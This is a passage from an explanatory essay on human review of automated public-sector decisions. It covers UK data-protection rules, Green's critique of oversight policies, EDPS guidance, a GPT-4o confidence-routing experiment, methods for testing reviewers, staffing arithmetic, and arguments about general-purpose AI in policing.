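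Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The application process and the legal basis for the grant also changed, so the drop does not mean that the software wrongly refused more than 10 million people. Gaffley's organisation, the Global Center on AI Governance, joined the appeal as a friend of the court, an outside party that offers legal arguments, so he is not a neutral observer. The government is defending the regulations, and the Supreme Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 25 August 2026.

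### Fewer rights with a reviewer than without one

In the UK, adding a reviewer can leave people worse off than full automation would. The system in the first worked example gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Suppose one agency fully automates these decisions and provides the safeguards in Article 22C. If 400 of the 1,000 people affected ask for human intervention and half of them succeed, 800 wrong decisions remain. If a second agency has the weaker reviewers from that example check every case, 1,030 wrong decisions remain.

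If the second agency's review counts as meaningful, the people affected have no Article 22C right to human intervention. They may still have an ordinary appeal, and LOTI notes that other transparency and review duties often apply to public bodies, but the first agency's claimants usually have these protections too. The success rates in this example are invented, and few people might use the right to human intervention if the agency explains it badly. The example still shows that a weak reviewer can fail to reduce errors and also remove a way to correct them.

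A claimant will also find it hard to prove that the review was nominal. She receives a letter signed by an official, while the agency holds the logs that show whether the official opened her file. The ICO's advice to record each reviewer's involvement would help if the claimant or the regulator can see the records, and if the records contain more than a ticked box marked "reviewed".

Under Article 22D, UK ministers may make regulations, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could decide that approval by an official who never opened the file does not count, which would give more people the Article 22C safeguards, or that a signature is enough.

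## Proposals for choosing, equipping and testing reviewers

Laws that require human review rarely require anyone to show that the reviewers catch errors. Green (2022) made this gap central to his criticism of such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He gathered 41 documents on how people should oversee algorithms in public bodies: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings about Allegheny County's screening tool and the risk scores used in American criminal courts. He found them through searches, academic papers and news stories, so they are not a representative sample. He sorted them by their main principle for human involvement.

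| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | New Jersey courts' policy on risk scores | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

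Green first argues that research does not support what these policies assume about reviewers. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, but they frequently do so to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing. The evidence about judges is weaker than the evidence about police, because a judge may lawfully consider factors that the score omits.

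He also argues that the promise of review makes it easier to adopt a bad system and blame someone else when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time.

Green summarised existing studies without pooling their results, and later experiments with professionals found more mixed results on how readily people accept bad advice. His argument about blame does not depend on those experiments. He points out that even perfect reviewers could not justify a system that violates people's rights, and that their success would make the system harder to oppose.

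### Evidence before approval

Green would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use should be banned outright, as he believes police facial recognition should be. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
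|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Michigan's fraud findings would belong in the "people alone" cell, because judging intent takes discretion.

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination before launch. It would first test members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then the staff who would do the job. It would also need a plan to monitor those staff after launch, for example by checking whether they override results more often for one racial group than another. Until the agency has such evidence, Green would assume that the review does not work.

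The agency would then publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal and answer public comments, as they do when they make regulations.

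None of the 41 policies required a test of people and algorithm together before launch, so Green had no working example to assess. Under his procedure, a public report describing Robodebt's income averaging would have let outside lawyers object before the first debt notice went out. But the Robodebt submission to ministers left out the key facts, and a report to a city council could do the same. The later monitoring matters as much as the approval, because short experiments may not predict how reviewers behave over time.

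### Three designs for oversight

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, draw on Green's work in a proposal for American public benefits. They wrote it for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights organisation, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates who fight technology-driven benefit cuts. They want caseworkers to see the applicant's original data, the software's interpretation of it, the factors behind the result, and the software's confidence and known faults. They also want caseworkers to have time to overturn results, and they don't want managers to reward them for speed.

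Managers would deal with faults that affect many cases. If the software keeps underestimating how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, someone with authority should correct it, so that caseworkers don't have to adjust every case. Managers should also investigate any sudden drop in how often staff override the software.

The most ambitious part of the proposal would give formal powers to applicants and recipients, or to an oversight body they can join. These powers might include approving or rejecting a system, and should at least include obtaining information from the agency and its contractors. Members would receive help with technical documents and pay that did not count against their benefits. This is a sensible use of money, because recipients can recognise errors that staff cannot. For example, the resident whose former partner still appeared on the Dutch register would have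 spotted the mistake at once.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban based their proposal on existing research, a workshop and their own experience. They acknowledge that research does not show which review techniques suit benefits decisions or what training reviewers need. Their introduction cites Green for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes. Green argued nearly the opposite, and a later chapter describes his findings more accurately.

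The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, focuses on the reviewer who can stop a result before it takes effect. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. The organisation and its supplier have to create these conditions. They should give reviewers enough time, train them on past failures and make sure they can override the system without fearing the consequences.

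From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the formal power to override the software, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

The EDPS also suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. This rule would be valuable in the UK, where a claimant can lose the rights attached to fully automated decisions because of a weak reviewer. The EDPS offers it as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

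The EDPS's evidence is mostly cases of failure in public services, medicine and transport. These cases show that a review can fail when one condition is missing, but not that a reviewer who meets all four will catch many errors. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well oversight performs.

Gaube and colleagues divide the work among the real-time, systemic and compliance layers described earlier. In each layer, somebody monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes, or passes the problem to another layer. For the refusal caused by the outdated register, the division might look like this:

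| Layer | Who acts | Information | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker | The file, the register entry and the applicant's reply | Correct this refusal and report the fault |
| Systemic | Product owner and developers | Refusals, overrides and complaints, grouped by cause | Change the rules, the data source or staff training |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Legal duties, complaint records and test results | Require the agency to fix the system |

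The framework also helps an agency work out why a reviewer failed to correct a fault. The information may never have reached her, or she may have overlooked or misread it. A better screen would help only if she overlooked it. If she noticed the fault and did nothing, she may have lacked the authority or skill to act, or the system may have given her no workable way to intervene. The Australian officers' software, for example, had no step for declining to cancel a benefit.

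Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that two overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. None of the examples concerned public benefits, and the exercise tested whether people could use the template, not whether it reduced errors. Evidence for the systemic and compliance layers is generally limited. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and similar controls for AI systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic conditions.

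### Which cases reach a person

An agency that cannot review every result has to choose which ones to send to a person. This choice is called routing, and it often depends on the software's confidence score for each result. Results that score above a threshold go out automatically, and staff check the rest.

Louise Yorke's *Beyond Accuracy*, a November 2026 paper that shares its main title with the one on weighting errors, tested how reliable such a rule is. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers from 1997 to 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions. She compared eight reasonable ways of setting up the task, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked the model to reason before answering.

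Across eight set-ups, the model agreed with the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of questions, but 24.3% of questions received different labels under different set-ups. Yorke then applied the same routing rule to all eight, flagging for review any label with a confidence score below 0.99. The share of labels flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

| | Default set-up | Model reasons first |
|---|---:|---:|
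| Accuracy of all labels | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Labels flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of unflagged labels | 83.6% | 68.7% |

If every disagreement with the human coders counts as an error, these figures imply that the rule would have sent reviewers about 240 of the 365 errors in the default set-up, but only about 6 of the 378 errors made when the model reasoned first. A reviewer who corrected 60% of the errors she saw would therefore correct about 39% of all errors in the default set-up and 1% when the model reasoned first. Better training would barely raise the second figure, because so few of those errors would reach her.

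Part of the gap arises because the procedure read the model's confidence score at one point in the output, which could come before the final answer when the model reasoned first. An agency could easily make the same mistake and would not notice it from the overall accuracy figures.

No reviewers took part, so the experiment shows which labels would have reached them but not what they would have done. It also used one older model on a task that did not affect anyone's benefits. Some of the human labels are debatable. For example, the coders classed a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis as law and crime, while three set-ups labelled it social welfare.

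Confidence scores do not help catch errors that the software makes with high confidence. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label, which differed from the human coders' label, so comparing the set-ups would not have exposed those disagreements either. Avola would have shown no uncertainty about the partner on the register. An agency therefore needs to check a random sample of the results that its routing rule let through. The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may get no correction. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low.

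### Testing the reviewers

Threat Image Projection tests whether airport security screeners notice threats. The software adds a fictional threat to an X-ray image at an unpredictable moment, then shows the screener whether she caught it. The EDPS recommends the technique to keep reviewers alert, but gives no detection rates.

A benefits agency could plant invented applications among its reviewers' ordinary cases. Suppose it plants 200 with wrong recommendations and 200 with right ones over several months. Reviewers correct 120 of the wrong recommendations and spoil four of the right ones. That gives a detection rate of 60% and a spoiling rate of 2%, the two reviewer rates in the residual-error formula.

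Allowing for sampling error, the detection rate is between about 53% and 67%, which is precise enough for most purposes, but the spoiling rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. For software that is wrong 1% of the time, review would slightly reduce the number of errors at a spoiling rate of 0.5% and greatly increase it at 5%. An agency with very accurate software therefore needs to plant many more correct cases than wrong ones.

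The agency would have to stop the invented cases before it sent any letters or payments. Reviewers could not phone an invented applicant unless somebody played the part, so the test would mainly measure how well they find errors visible in the file. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may be more alert than usual and seem better than they are.

To find out whether the software makes reviewers' decisions worse, an agency can record their judgement before they see its result. Suppose a reviewer decides 80 of 100 cases correctly on her own, but only 60 after seeing a wrong recommendation in each. Her unaided judgement is fairly good, but she gets 20 more cases wrong after seeing the recommendations. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which wrong advice had less influence on people who decided first. The EDPS notes that some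 AI-assisted radiology services encourage clinicians to decide before seeing the software's result.

Deciding before seeing the software's output takes about as long as working without the software, so an agency might reserve this method for a sample of cases or for serious accusations such as fraud. The method also does not fix bad procedures, such as the Dutch benefits agency's failure to send reminders.

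Another test is to have a second reviewer decide the same case without seeing the first one's answer. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly objects to 2% of correct results, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one objection is enough to change the result, the pair will catch 84% of errors but change about 4% of correct results. If both must object, they will catch only 36% of errors but change almost no correct results. The agency could avoid choosing between these rules by sending disagreements to a third person who makes fresh enquiries.

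Reviewers often make related mistakes. Two caseworkers who rely on the same outdated register will both approve the same wrong refusal, and their agreement will make it look correct. SNAP already has second reviewers who at least come from a different organisation, since federal staff re-examine some of the cases that states have checked. When a second reviewer can see the first one's decision, each may rely on the other, like the two overseers in the hiring example.

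Agencies can also compare override rates with known error rates. According to the EDPS, an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If 5% of the recommendations were wrong, police could have reached that rate by overriding every wrong one and no others. If 20% were wrong, they could have corrected at most a quarter of the errors, because they overrode only 5% of all recommendations.

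More generally, the detection rate cannot be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. The EDPS gives no error rate for VioGén, so the audit's figure does not show how careful the officers were. The London police result is more informative because the researchers knew how accurate the matches were. For example, if 20 of every 100 matches had been correct, officers would have judged 60 correct and so accepted at least 40 false ones.

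The same comparison helps managers interpret a sudden fall in overrides. If the rate drops from 10% to 3%, the software may have improved or the staff may have stopped reading the files. Managers could find out which by having a fresh sample of cases checked independently.

Someone other than the reviewers' own managers should run these tests, or at least check them. Michigan's later review of its fraud findings lacked this independence. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or make mistakes. His proposal includes rotating auditors and publishing the results of tests of human oversight.

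### Staff, minutes and the queue

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that oversight costs will probably offset some of the savings agencies expect from AI. They don't estimate how long a proper review takes, so this example uses invented figures. An agency makes 1,000 automated decisions a day and sends 300 to ten reviewers. Each reviewer has six hours a day for casework, which gives the team 3,600 minutes, or 12 minutes per case.

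| Minutes per case | Cases reviewed per day | Backlog after 20 working days | Working days to clear the backlog with no new cases |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 240 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 20 | 180 | 2,400 | 13 |

At 12 minutes per case, the team can keep up but has no spare time. If one reviewer misses a week, 150 cases pile up and the others can't clear them. At 15 minutes, which might allow a short call to the claimant, the agency needs 13 reviewers. If each day it also plants 15 test cases and has a second person review 30 real ones, it needs 15 reviewers.

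A change to the software can overwhelm the same team. If the agency's routing rule varied as much as Yorke's, 1,000 decisions a day could produce from 9 to 410 reviews. At 15 minutes each, 9 reviews would take less than half of one reviewer's day, while 410 would be more than 17 reviewers could finish in a day. The agency should therefore test the routing rule again whenever it changes the model or its instructions, before it plans the next month's staffing.

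A manager with 1,200 cases waiting can hire people, send fewer cases to review or shorten each review. Shortening reviews is the easiest option to hide. The reviewer stops calling claimants, though a call may have been the only step that would reveal an outdated register entry.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming people eligible when delays in oversight hold up their decisions. This would shift the burden of these delays from applicants to the agency and give managers a strong reason to hire enough reviewers. It would work only if the agency promised not to reclaim benefits from applicants later found ineligible. Without that promise, families could end up with large debts because the agency had too few staff.

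### When the software writes the analysis

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that human review cannot work for many of the tasks that public bodies now want to give AI. They write about policing, and their objection concerns general-purpose AI, models that will attempt almost any task described in words. A purpose-built tool might give an officer a risk score to combine with what she knows about the case, but a general-purpose model that summarises the case file does her analysis for her.

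To find a mistake in the summary, the officer has to know what a correct one would contain. She can read the whole file to find out, but then the software has saved her little or no time, and if she skips the file, her approval is a formality. Mistakes are also harder to notice because the model can write a wrong summary as fluently as a right one. Relins and Birks propose pausing the operational use of such models in policing until researchers have tested them on specific police tasks.

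Their paper presents an argument and does not test any officers. The best reply is that some mistakes take much less work to find than the original analysis took to write. If a file takes 90 minutes to read and the model's summary makes 12 statements, each with a page reference, an officer who spends a minute checking each statement can find invented or distorted ones in 12 minutes.

She will not discover that the summary left out an earlier threat to the victim, and the objection is right about omissions like this. The police force could have staff read one file in 20 in full, which would raise the average time to 16.5 minutes per case. This would reveal how often the summaries omit something important, but it would not protect victims whose files nobody read in full.

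Relins and Birks also doubt that anyone can properly measure the accuracy of general-purpose models, because the models' outputs are so open-ended. Yorke's experiment shows that it is possible when the task is fixed, since she scored GPT-4o against human labels much as she could have scored a purpose-built classifier. Relins and Birks argue that packaging a general-purpose model for one narrow task does not solve the problem, because the model keeps its biases and persuasive style. This is a good reason to test for more than accuracy, but the measured error rate is still meaningful. Yorke's results also partly support Relins and Birks, because modest changes to the set-up altered many labels and made the routing rule almost useless. A police force would have to repeat its tests after every such change.

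The reply is therefore convincing for sorting documents or extracting dates, where a checker can compare each answer with its source. It is much weaker for summaries and assessments in which an omission could put someone in danger. Relins and Birks add that a force may not know in advance which summaries those are. An officer may generate an incident summary to save time on paperwork, and a supervisor may later use it to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child's safety. The force could mark every summary that nobody has compared with the full file, and require the supervisor to read the file before making such a decision.
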